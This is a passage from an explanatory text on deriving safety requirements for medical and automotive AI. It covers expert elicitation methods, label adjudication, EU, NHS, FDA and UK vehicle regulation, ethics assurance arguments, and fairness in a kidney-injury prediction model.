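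In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (2026), Rangel, Studinski and colleagues asked nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario to score each failure alone, then discuss the results, especially where scores were far apart. Nobody had to change a score. Disagreement shrank after the group rewrote vague failures as concrete examples, but it remained widest for detectability, the score for whether anyone would notice a failure. This is a problem for any system that relies on a doctor to catch its errors.

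The group also tried a replacement for the risk priority number. In 2019, American and German car-industry bodies introduced a lookup table, called Action Priority, that gives severity the most weight and detectability the least. It sorts failures into high, medium and low priority. Rangel and colleagues compared it with the traditional rule, which selects the top quarter of risk priority numbers plus anything with a severity of at least 8. They combined the nine physicists' scores for 63 failures in three ways:

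| Way of combining the scores | Traditional rule selects | Action Priority selects |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all three scores | 24 | 8 |
| Highest score anyone gave | 30 | 38 |
| Lowest occurrence, highest severity, average detectability | 30 | 7 |

They concluded that Action Priority seemed less affected by differences in scoring, but their own counts suggest otherwise. It selected between 7 and 38 failures, while the traditional rule selected between 24 and 30. In the version they preferred, which selected 7, Action Priority did not select 16 failures with a severity of 8 or 9, including the loss of a treatment beam when data moves between two computer systems. Action Priority uses a lookup table, which avoids the faulty multiplication, but its results still depend on whose scores are used.

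### Labels that experts settle by discussion

Disagreement between experts also affects the data. In supervised learning, developers often treat a doctor's reading of an image as the correct answer, and a test of the model can be no better than those readings. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this in AMLAS with a study of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause loss of sight. They report that the same model made 30% fewer errors once its developers replaced labels from a majority vote of three retinal specialists with labels the same specialists had settled by discussion (adjudication).

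The study itself, *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017) by Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, supports the general point but does not report that comparison. None of the roughly 1.67 million training images had adjudicated labels. The developers used such labels to choose the model's settings, on 3,737 other images, and for the final test. The new model was better than an older one at detecting at least moderate disease, with an area under the curve of 0.986 against 0.942 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork). But the developers had also added training images, raised the image resolution and changed the network's design, so this result does not show how much the labels contributed, and an engineer should not use the 30% figure in a safety case.

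The study does measure well how much a majority vote can miss. Three specialists graded the test images separately, then discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. They agreed that 210 images showed at least moderate disease. Individually, they had spotted between 74% and 82% of these. Their majority vote had found 185, or 88.1%, and they agreed on the other 25 only after discussion.

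The choice of labels could decide whether a model passes. Suppose a requirement allows a model to miss at most 10% of such cases. A model that reproduced the majority vote exactly would miss none when tested against that vote and would pass, but it would miss 11.9% when tested against the adjudicated labels and would fail.

Poor test labels can also hide progress. In Krause and colleagues' tests for mild or worse disease, raising the image resolution seemed to help only slightly when results were measured against majority-vote labels. The area under the curve rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when they were measured against adjudicated labels. A team with only the majority-vote labels might have dropped a change that worked.

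An adjudicated label is still the opinion of the same three specialists who first voted on the images, and a persuasive specialist can talk the others into a mistake during discussion. Comparing two separate panels is a stricter test of reliability, and *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* does this for chest X-rays. The majority votes of the two panels of radiologists often disagreed on several major findings. Discussion usually resolved disagreements within a panel in two rounds or fewer, and it brought the two panels into closer agreement on most findings.

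Adjudicating every label would be impractical, but Krause and colleagues' adjudicated tuning set was equivalent to only 0.22% of their training images. Teams whose experts can discuss only a few labels should probably start with the test data, because those labels are used to judge whether the model meets its requirements. The same applies to tests in which clinicians grade a chatbot's answers.

### Delphi rounds and the Sheffield protocol

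In a group discussion, a consultant who speaks first can settle the matter before a nurse has spoken. The Delphi method tries to prevent this by having experts answer separately. A coordinator then sends them an anonymous summary, and they may revise their answers. *Enhancing patient care quality and safety under the hospital-wide "One Bed" model* applies this method to FMEA scores. Twelve team members scored each risk independently, the project leader reported the mean and standard deviation, and the members adjusted their scores in a second round. The team then considered that it had reached consensus.

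Experts can reach this sort of consensus without being accurate. Suppose 11 people give a failure an occurrence score of 2 and a ward nurse who sees it every week gives it an 8. The nurse learns from the summary only that everyone else disagrees, and may well come down to 3. If participants gave a one-line reason with each score and saw each other's reasons along with the averages, the other 11 might raise their scores instead.

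The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) keeps the discussion but puts private judgement before it. It is meant for uncertain quantities, such as the share of a model's misses that a radiologist would catch. A session goes roughly like this:

1. A facilitator goes through the available evidence with the experts and has them practise on another question.
2. Each expert privately writes down a range of plausible values and how likely the truth is to fall in different parts of it.
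3. The facilitator fits a probability curve to each expert's answers and shows all the curves together.
4. The experts explain their differences, then agree on the curve that a rational, impartial observer would draw after listening to them.

The last step lets people agree on a curve without giving up their own opinions. Because the result is a full curve, engineers can choose a cautious value from it. The hospital in the earlier example had 50 cancers a year and tolerated one miss. If the group thinks there is only a 5% chance that radiologists catch fewer than 60% of the model's misses, the team could plan for 60%. The model could then miss at most 1 / (50 × 0.4), or 5%, of cancers.

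A good facilitator can keep one person from dominating, but SHELF includes no check of how well the experts estimate. A panel can therefore have an excellent discussion and still agree on a probability distribution that is far too narrow.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

The statistician Roger Cooke's classical model does include such a check. Before estimating the quantity of interest, experts answer test questions whose true values the analyst knows but they do not. For each question, they give three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bands. If the experts judge their uncertainty correctly, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall in the respective bands.

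The calibration score measures how well the actual shares match. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formula, in which N is the number of questions, sₖ the actual share in band k and pₖ the expected share:

I = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

Calibration = the probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × I

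In plain terms, the score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. Here are two imaginary experts who each answer ten questions:

| | Lowest band | Second | Third | Highest band | I | 2N × I | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | – | – | – |
| Expert A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
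| Expert B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.531 | 10.62 | 0.014 |

For expert A, the two outer bands each contribute 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.069, and the two inner bands each contribute 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.047. The four contributions sum to 0.044. Expert B is overconfident, because half of the true answers fell outside ranges that should have held 90% of them.

Ten questions make a rough test. Nobody can score above 0.83, because ten answers cannot be split into shares of exactly 0.05 and 0.45. If just one of A's answers had fallen in the lowest band instead of the third, A's score would have dropped to 0.31. An analyst could ask more questions, but each one takes up the experts' time, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020).

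Calibration alone would reward people for giving very wide ranges that are of no use to anyone, so Cooke multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges:

Information = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ), averaged over the questions

Here rₖ is the fraction of the whole range that band k covers. Suppose that range always runs from 0 to 100, and that A typically answers 20, 50 and 80 while B answers 40, 50 and 60. A's information score is then 0.23 and B's is 1.15. Multiplying each expert's information score by their calibration score gives about 0.19 for A and about 0.016 for B, so A gets 92% of the weight despite being much vaguer. Analysts usually also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to experts below it.

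### Evidence for and against weighting

There is a good case for testing experts in some way. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, reviewed 33 applications of the model between 2006 and March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. An ordinary panel is therefore likely to include several people whose stated ranges are unreliable, and whom organizers can't identify by job title.

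It is less clear whether the weights improve on a simple average. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of an earlier set of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this comparison favoured Cooke's method, because the researchers judged the results on the same questions they had used to set the weights, and used the same formula, calibration times information, both to set the weights and to decide the winner.

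Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, deal with the first objection. They set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights still beat the simple average in 26 of the 33 later studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. But the second objection still applies, because they again scored the results by multiplying calibration by information. On the held-out questions, the weighted estimates had about twice the information of the simple average but only about 75% of its calibration.

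That trade-off is reasonable for many purposes but less attractive for a safety requirement, where engineers mostly want to know how bad things could plausibly be. A narrow range that misses the true value more often could lead them to set a limit that is too loose. They could reasonably use the weighted estimate for planning and the wider, equal-weight range for the limit, or calculate the requirement both ways and investigate if the results differ greatly.

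Calleo points out that the calibration formula also assumes the test questions are independent. Suppose all ten concern sepsis patients at one hospital in one winter, and that winter brought an unusually severe strain of flu. Every answer might be higher than a sensible expert would expect, and the formula would count one surprise ten times. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them when questions were related. In three real studies from the social sciences, 18 to 21 questions were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding more questions from the same source helps less and less. If every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to no more than about 15 independent ones.

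Analysts have used the classical model for questions such as volcanic hazards and melting ice sheets, where nobody can run an experiment. A team building a medical AI could use it to estimate how many of the model's misses a radiologist would catch. Test questions could come from past audits, such as how many of last year's cancers the first reader overlooked, and should cover several hospitals and years to limit the problem Calleo describes. Even then, radiologists who are well calibrated about their own past work could be badly wrong about how they will read a scan that a model has just marked as clear, because few of them will have done it often. For estimating how many misses they would catch, an experiment like the simulated ward for the AI Clinician would be more useful than any weighting of opinions.

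## Legal duties as a source of requirements

Laws and official standards also impose safety requirements, which apply whether or not a project's experts agree with them. Few are written in a form that an engineer can test, so someone has to find the duty, interpret it for the particular use, choose a measure, and record who interpreted it.

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, shows how much work this can take. It sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most medical devices that use AI. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text with the amendments of July 2026 marked. Suppose a company builds a pump that adjusts a patient's vasopressor by itself:

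1. Find the duty. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it, with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state".
2. Interpret it for the use. An engineer might assume that the pump should simply stop. But vasopressors wear off within minutes, and a sudden drop in dose was one of the hazards in the sepsis workshop. Holding the current rate avoids the drop, but could be dangerous if the nurse pressed the button because the rate was wrong. An intensive-care doctor has to choose.
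3. Choose a measure. For example: "Within two seconds of a stop command, the pump shall hold its current rate, make no further automatic changes, and sound an alarm until a nurse confirms or changes the rate."
4. Record who made the interpretation, their reasons, and the version of the law they used.

The version matters because the law can change after the team has finished. Article 4 used to require companies and hospitals to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support AI literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. A hospital that based its training requirement on the old wording can now decide whether to keep that requirement, but only if someone recorded where it came from.

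A team that stops after the second step has little to test. Harrison, Despotou and Arvanitis, in *Hazards for the Implementation and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the concerns in British policy, standards and guidance into themes and derived four hazards for medical AI. One is "ineffective use" of the product, and its causes include a lack of "buy-in from users". They left likelihood out of scope and set no limits. A hospital could use their table as a checklist, but not to decide whether a product is safe enough.

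### A hazard log, a safety case and a named clinician

In England, the standard DCB0129 covers manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use it. Both require a hazard log, a safety case and a Clinical Safety Officer. The officer, an experienced, registered clinician trained in risk management, approves the safety documents. Having this officer makes the fourth step easier because a named person has accepted each judgement, though that person may also attract blame that belongs to others.

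NHS England's documents differ on the legal force of the standards. *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes them as legally required. According to the *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. That usually means they must take a standard into account and need a good reason to depart from it. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law, changing the duty to "must comply" on 7 July 2025 and allowing it to extend to IT suppliers since 5 February 2026. The weaker duty still applies to the existing versions, but NHS England expects future revisions to use the new powers.

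Purchasing rules can make the duty more specific. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to keep a hazard log that follows each hazard from detection to monitoring, with version control or timestamps. A reviewer can check this by opening the file, but would find it much harder to tell whether the log contains the right hazards, and real logs often have entries too vague to help.

The standards also contain little about machine learning. NHS England held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025, and all of them identified gaps, including AI governance. Its consultation has now closed, and the next step is to publish a response that proposes how to revise the standards, although some new templates and guidance may come sooner.

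### Setting the acceptable level of risk

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It requires the manufacturer to set criteria for acceptable risk, apply them to each risk, and then judge the remaining risk as a whole. The criteria must take account of regulations, the state of the art and known concerns of stakeholders, so consulting people is part of the duty. But the standard does not specify acceptable levels of risk.

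The maker of a sepsis dosing system could require that the system recommend a dose change above 0.75 for no more than 3% of patients, the rate Jia and colleagues found among doctors. Their modified model, at 8%, would fail this criterion but would pass if the maker set the limit at 10%. Both criteria have the form the standard requires, and only the reasons behind them could show which is better.

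Manufacturers who follow ISO 14971 must still follow DCB0129 where it applies. NHS England explains that the two standards share core principles but DCB0129 has its own obligations. A company can reasonably keep one list of hazards for both, as long as it records which standard each entry is for.

### The AI Act's duties and dates

An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment under certain EU product laws. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* notes that only a narrow group of medical devices, such as some that manufacturers may certify themselves, can fall outside this rule. A dosing adviser like the AI Clinician would probably be high-risk.

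| Article | Duty | What the team still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Reduce each remaining risk, and the total, until it is "judged to be acceptable" | Who judges, and what rate of harm they accept |
| 10, data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data that suit the place of use | Whether records from one Boston hospital suit a ward in Germany |
| 14, human oversight | Enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias and to override the system | How often doctors must catch a wrong dose |
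| 15, accuracy | Reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and state it in the instructions | What level is appropriate |

Requiring only that doctors be aware of automation bias is weak, because a warning on the screen might satisfy the requirement even if doctors kept accepting bad advice. A team could set a stricter requirement based on the simulated ward, where doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations: "In a simulation with realistic time pressure, doctors shall stop at least 90% of unsafe doses."

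Article 9 is stricter about tests. It requires developers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so they can't choose the pass mark after seeing the result. Jia and colleagues would have struggled to meet this rule, because they had not defined how close to clinicians' practice was close enough.

Article 9 can also conflict with a manufacturer's own criteria. It requires design measures that eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", whereas ISO 14971 lets the manufacturer set a level at which a risk is acceptable. A hard limit on dose changes is technically feasible, for example, but some patients may need a large change. To omit the limit, the team would have to argue that it creates a new risk of undertreatment. Article 9 leaves some room for that argument because it also covers the overall remaining risk. The argument needs clinical evidence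 and a written record.

The Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, while the NHS standards concentrate on harm to patients. It requires the provider to manage only those risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. The provider may be able to do little to prevent a nurse from connecting a syringe to the wrong line. In England, DCB0160 makes the hospital responsible for risks of this kind.

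The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules were to apply by 2 August 2027.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for guidelines on combining the Act with product law |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for rules that limit duties where product law already gives equal protection |
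| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as some biometric systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

A device already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. This gives manufacturers a reason to avoid significant design changes to older devices, even changes that would make them safer.

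### Planned changes under American guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with updates more directly. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers devices whose makers expect to change the model after approval. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a manufacturer can get a plan approved along with the device, and then make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the three parts of a plan, which for a sepsis dosing system might look like this:

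- Planned modification: retrain the model once a year on recent patients, with the same inputs and the same choice of doses.
- Method: test each new version on patients left out of training, and release it only if no more than 3% would receive a dose change above 0.75.
- Impact assessment: compare the benefits and risks of the update, including for patients with several failing organs.

Extending the system to children would be outside this plan and probably need a new submission. The second part is effectively an ML safety requirement, and the manufacturer has to commit to it before the new version exists. Clinicians should help write the plan because they will have less influence over each later update.

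The guidance is not law. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that such documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". A company may propose another way of meeting the law, but it would need to persuade the FDA.

The FDA's broader guidance is less settled. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a January 2025 draft labeled "Not for Implementation", covers the whole life of a device and includes appendices on usability testing and an example "model card", a short public summary of a model. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list of lower priorities, while Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the agency's guidance topics for the 2027 fiscal year. For devices built on generative AI, which produces text or images, the FDA (2026) has published only a discussion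 paper, released in August. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

### Measuring a careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles to use when deciding whether a self-driving vehicle may go on the road. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes the phrase as the existing legal benchmark for human drivers. A court can apply this benchmark to one driver in one incident, after the event, without a general definition, but a regulator has to apply it in advance to a machine that may drive millions of miles.

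The phrase sets a higher standard than the average driver meets, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose these people drive a fifth of all miles and crash five times as often per mile as careful drivers, who drive the rest. The average crash rate is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 times the careful drivers' rate. A vehicle that crashed 30% less than average would still crash 26% more than a careful driver (0.7 × 1.8 = 1.26).

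The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation on the draft principles, describes a long disagreement over how safe the vehicles should be. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had offered three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. All respondents wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. In a later consultation, 56% supported the "competent and careful" standard and 39% opposed it.

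Even people who accept the phrase can measure it in different ways:

| Measure | Possible test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Examiners assess control, response to hazards, obedience to traffic rules, dealings with other road users, and adaptation to conditions | A vehicle could behave well in the test and badly in a rare situation |
| A reference driver | Compare the vehicle with a driver good enough to enter examiner training, as the Dutch authority proposes | High skill in an assessment does not give a crash rate |
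| Fault | Count the crashes the vehicle causes | Someone has to assign blame for each crash |
| Crash rate | Require x% fewer collisions than human drivers | Needs a very large number of miles |
| Rank | Match the safest y% of drivers | Most drivers crash too rarely for anyone to rank them reliably |

The Department for Transport chose a standard based on behaviour. It considered a numerical target but found that British trials are too small to produce enough data, that risk varies between types of road, and that some police forces' collision records have been unreliable. Crash figures also arrive too late to inform the first decision to allow a vehicle on the road.

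The objection about data is strong. Suppose careful drivers have one serious crash every 10 million miles. The probability that a fleet with the same rate would drive M million miles without a serious crash is e^(−M/10), which falls to 5% at about 30 million miles. A fleet would therefore need to drive about 30 million miles without a serious crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it was safer than careful drivers. This would take a hundred cars, each driving 100 miles a day, more than eight years. Even a fleet twice as safe as careful drivers would have only a 22% chance of passing this test.

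But large fleets can produce useful statistics. The department cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, which found that its vehicles had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles to January 2025. Under the draft principles, a company using such figures in Britain would have to compare its vehicles with human drivers in similar places and circumstances, using data that sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. RoSPA, the accident-prevention charity, warns that overall comparisons can hide important differences, for example between conditions. The draft principles partly address this by telling companies to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users.

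The weak point in the behavioural approach is the inference from good behaviour to safety. The department considers that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. A human driving test can be short because examiners already know that anyone who can handle a roundabout can also recognise a child in a costume. A machine may have one ability without the other, so its test needs to cover situations that no examiner would think to test a human on.

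The draft's ten principles are also not yet testable. The fourth requires vehicles to adapt their driving to road and weather conditions. Gauerhof and colleagues' car, for example, has 50 metres to stop from 60 km/h, and loses 20 km/h per second when braking on a damp road. If heavier rain halved that braking rate, the car would need six seconds and the full 50 metres to stop, leaving no time to react. If the brakes took half a second to act, the car could go no faster than about 55 km/h and still stop within 50 metres. An engineer could therefore write, "In heavy rain, the vehicle shall approach a crossing at no more than 55 km/h." A driving examiner might reply that a careful driver would go much slower, because spray also hides people on the pavement.

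Members of the public would probably find the examiner's reasoning more natural. In six workshops for the department, participants described careful driving more in terms of behaviour than statistics, and one suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark. Participants moderately supported the legal phrase but found it somewhat ambiguous.

The consultation opened on 17 June 2026 and proposed a standard equal to that of careful and competent drivers. Some earlier respondents had called that standard unambitious for a machine that never gets tired. The department replied that nobody had defined a higher one, and that setting one could delay vehicles that would save lives. It also wanted to match a draft United Nations regulation, which uses nearly the same words and could take effect in early 2027. BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, gives 9 September 2026 as the closing date.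 Depending on the outcome, ministers will put the final statement before Parliament in 2027.

### Compliance and convenient opinions

Meeting a duty of this kind doesn't show that a system is safe. One of the two manufacturers that Laher and colleagues interviewed required its model, which predicts who will need unplanned care, to have an area under the curve above 0.80, where 1 is perfect. The company had a metric and a threshold, much as the AI Act will require. But the figure does not show how many patients are harmed because the model missed them, or whether those patients come mostly from one group. Laher and colleagues do not suggest that the company broke any rule.

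Supporters of fixed duties worry more about leaving them out, because a manufacturer chooses its own experts, often pays them, and can keep asking until one accepts the result. Even honest researchers can slip into adjusting their criteria to get a better result. Bagheri and colleagues, for example, adjusted the thresholds for their insulin model until more of its properties held. A duty to set the threshold in advance makes such changes visible. A company could still set a generous threshold at the start, but a regulator can at least ask for the reasons.

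In early 2026, members of the European Parliament considered moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of its duties would not apply directly. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful obligations. Industry groups wanted device law to be the only route, but MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* describes the outcome as "parallel requirements" under the Act and device law. The industry did get a delay to 2028, and the Commission can now limit duties that device law already covers equally well. Osborne Clarke describes a separate proposal to revise device law that includes the same move, so the question may return.

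All 11 of NHS England's focus groups also supported mandatory requirements, and participants thought voluntary compliance would not be enough. Some participants were Clinical Safety Officers, whose role exists because of the standards, but manufacturers also took part and had less reason to favour extra work. Participants preferred stricter rules for high-risk products and more flexibility elsewhere, rather than having every detail fixed.

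The same division makes sense for clinical limits. A law can require a company to set its threshold before testing, name the clinician who approved it and keep the reasons on file. A dose written into law might go out of date when a new trial reports, but these requirements will not. American hospitals report on SEP-1, a federal quality measure that calls for many patients with sepsis to receive 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, though doctors still disagree about whether some of those patients need less.

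## Ethical principles and disagreements over acceptable risk

A company can set a limit on acceptable risk before testing, as the AI Act will require, and meet that limit while most of the harm still falls on people who gain nothing from the system. A risk rating would not show this, because it leaves out who is harmed. An ethical assessment also covers who benefits, who bears the risk, whether those people agreed to it, and who is accountable when something goes wrong.

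*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the safety case to cover all of these except the last, which it leaves to a separate argument. The extended case is an argument that using a system is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. An objection counts only if it is reasonable.

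### The ethics assurance argument

The argument uses four principles from medical ethics: do good, avoid unjustified harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just. Porter and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary robo-taxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station.

The team begins with benefits. For each group that might gain, it records the kind of benefit, how likely it is, how much it matters to that group, and how someone will check that it continues. Porter and colleagues want evidence at this stage, quoting the risk ethicist Hansson's view that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". For example, a council that expects cleaner air from electric robo-taxis has to measure the air.

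The team then does the same for harms, and considers a wider range than a guideword workshop would. Besides injuries, it includes anxiety, cameras that film passers-by, worse detection of the kinds of pedestrians who are rare in the training data, and taxi drivers' loss of work. A safety case built with AMLAS would supply part of the evidence about these harms.

To assess autonomy, the team asks whether the system manipulates or deceives people, whether it responds to what they care about, and whether they can consent, opt out, or stop it. Pedestrians can't consent individually, so Porter and colleagues would let a trustworthy regulator consent for them. This is a weak substitute because residents can hardly avoid the street outside the way a patient can refuse a treatment.

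Each of these steps produces a table. Combined, and cut down to a few groups, they might look like this:

| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Limit on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Crashes, loss of privacy | The car may pick up strangers |
| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Collisions, filming | They cannot opt out |
| Human taxi drivers | None without retraining or compensation | Loss of work | They cannot opt out |
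| Developer and operator | Income | Lawsuits, damaged reputation | None |

The team considers justice last, reading along the rows. No group may bear risk without any benefit, or for a minimal benefit without compensation, and nobody's autonomy may be unduly limited. Porter and colleagues provisionally assume that nobody should deploy the system if the team cannot fix a row that breaks one of these rules. The taxi drivers' row fails until someone offers them retraining or other work. The team also checks whether the service would entrench existing inequalities, for instance because disabled people could not use it or poorer residents had to go further to find an affordable ride. Finally, the people affected discuss what remains and propose changes until all of them can accept the result.

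Reading along the rows can reveal a problem that isn't visible in an average. For example, the sepsis model in Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment looked better than clinicians overall but worse for patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. If the model really is worse for those patients, they bear a risk and gain nothing, and the first rule would bar its use for them however large the average gain.

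Transparency supports every step. The people who judge the argument need true, relevant, clear and sufficient information about how the system works and why its developers made the choices they did.

Munn calls ethical principles for AI meaningless because they are too abstract to apply, isolated because engineering labs ignore them, and toothless because nothing enforces them. Porter and colleagues reply that their structure defines its terms and has a fixed place for trade-offs, and that regulators increasingly draw on ethical frameworks. This only partly answers the criticism. They concede that nobody has settled how to measure psychological harm or a loss of autonomy, and words such as "unduly" and "reasonably" are as hard to test as "sufficient" was in the sepsis requirements. They also leave open how far the list of groups should extend. Including the people who mine the metals and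 label the images could make the rule against uncompensated risk block almost any product, but stopping at the edge of the city would leave out some of the people who are worst off.

### From a principle to a requirement

Porter and colleagues mention that a passenger travelling alone at night might not want the robo-taxi to collect a drunken stag party. An engineer could turn that into a requirement:

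1. Principle: respect people's autonomy.
2. What it means here: the car should take account of things its passengers care about, including who gets in with them.
3. Requirement: "Between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., the vehicle shall not pick up anyone else during a trip unless the passenger agreed to share before it began."
4. Test: run 1,000 simulated night trips in which the passenger has declined to share. Any extra pick-up is a failure.

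The second step has to come from passengers, because an engineer trying to shorten waiting times would probably see shared rides as an improvement. The requirement is also incomplete. If a private ride costs three times as much, some passengers will "agree" to share only because they can't afford to refuse.

Medical systems have the same difficulty. Richardson, Smith and colleagues (2021) held 15 focus groups with 87 patients for *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, and the patients wanted to be able to opt out of AI in their care. A hospital can easily add an opt-out to a form, but it is of little use unless a clinician is available who can still do the task without the software. The requirement therefore has to cover staffing and training too.

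### Fairness as a data requirement

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, common among hospital patients and often preventable if doctors have enough warning. In 2019, Google's DeepMind and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) published a model that predicts it up to 48 hours ahead. They developed it on the records of 703,782 patients, of whom 6.38% were women, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women*. The model predicted 56.0% of episodes in men and 44.8% in women.

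The obvious remedy is to add women to the data, and Jie Cao and colleagues at the University of Michigan tried a version of this. They used VA records to build a simpler reconstruction of the model, then continued training it on patients from their own hospital, about half of whom were women. The university's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* describes the change as a small extension, from 160 decision trees to 170. The table gives the area under the curve for predicting severe injury.

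| Tested on | Version | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan patients | Original | 0.763 | 0.827 |
| Michigan patients | Extended | 0.855 | 0.886 |
| Veterans | Original | 0.711 | 0.839 |
| Veterans | Extended | 0.691 | 0.828 |

The extra training halved the gap at Michigan but slightly widened it among veterans. Cao and colleagues then selected Michigan women who resembled the women veterans in age, race and existing illness, and the model worked about as well for them as for other Michigan women. Cao suspects that VA hospitals treat women differently from men in ways that affect the records. But the women added in the extra training were not veterans, so the simpler remedy of adding more records from women at VA hospitals might still have helped.

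Those records are scarcer than the percentages suggest. The reconstruction used data on about 15,700 women veterans, which sounds like plenty, but only 94 of them developed severe kidney injury. A requirement that "half the patients shall be women" would therefore count the wrong thing. A better pair of requirements might be:

- Model: "At the alert threshold used on the ward, the model shall detect at least 80% of severe kidney injuries in women, and at least 80% in men."
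- Test data: "The test data shall include at least 250 women with severe kidney injury, from the hospitals that will use the model."

The model requirement sets a minimum for each sex because a rule that demanded only equal results could be met by making the model worse for men. The figure of 250 comes from the margin of error. If a model detects 80% of cases, the 95% margin with n cases is about 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), which is five percentage points when n is 250. With all 94 women, the margin would be eight points. Cao and colleagues kept a fifth of the veterans for testing, and a fifth of the 94 women would give a margin of about 18 points, too wide to tell a good model from a poor one. Because only about 0.6% of the women veterans had a severe injury, finding 250 cases would take roughly 42,000 women, or more than two and a half years of the VA data that Cao and colleagues used. A team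 that can't wait that long should at least state in the safety case how uncertain the model's results for women are.

Unbalanced data do not always have this effect. *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* tested whether intensive-care models trained on one sex worked for the other, and found no problem after correcting for different rates of kidney injury. A newer intensive-care model, in *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time*, had an area under the curve of about 0.82 to 0.84 in both women and men. This is good but incomplete evidence of fairness, because a model with the same area under the curve for two groups can still miss more cases in one of them at the threshold the ward uses.

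### How many errors people allow a machine

People may hold an AI model to a stricter standard than a doctor, even when the model treats every group alike. A radiology department in Copenhagen was surprised at how sceptical it became of its new knee osteoarthritis software after the software got the first patient wrong. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes how the department then surveyed its staff, from radiologists to secretaries, at a morning meeting in February 2022. It asked them what error rate was acceptable for human readers of these X-rays, and then what rate was acceptable for AI.

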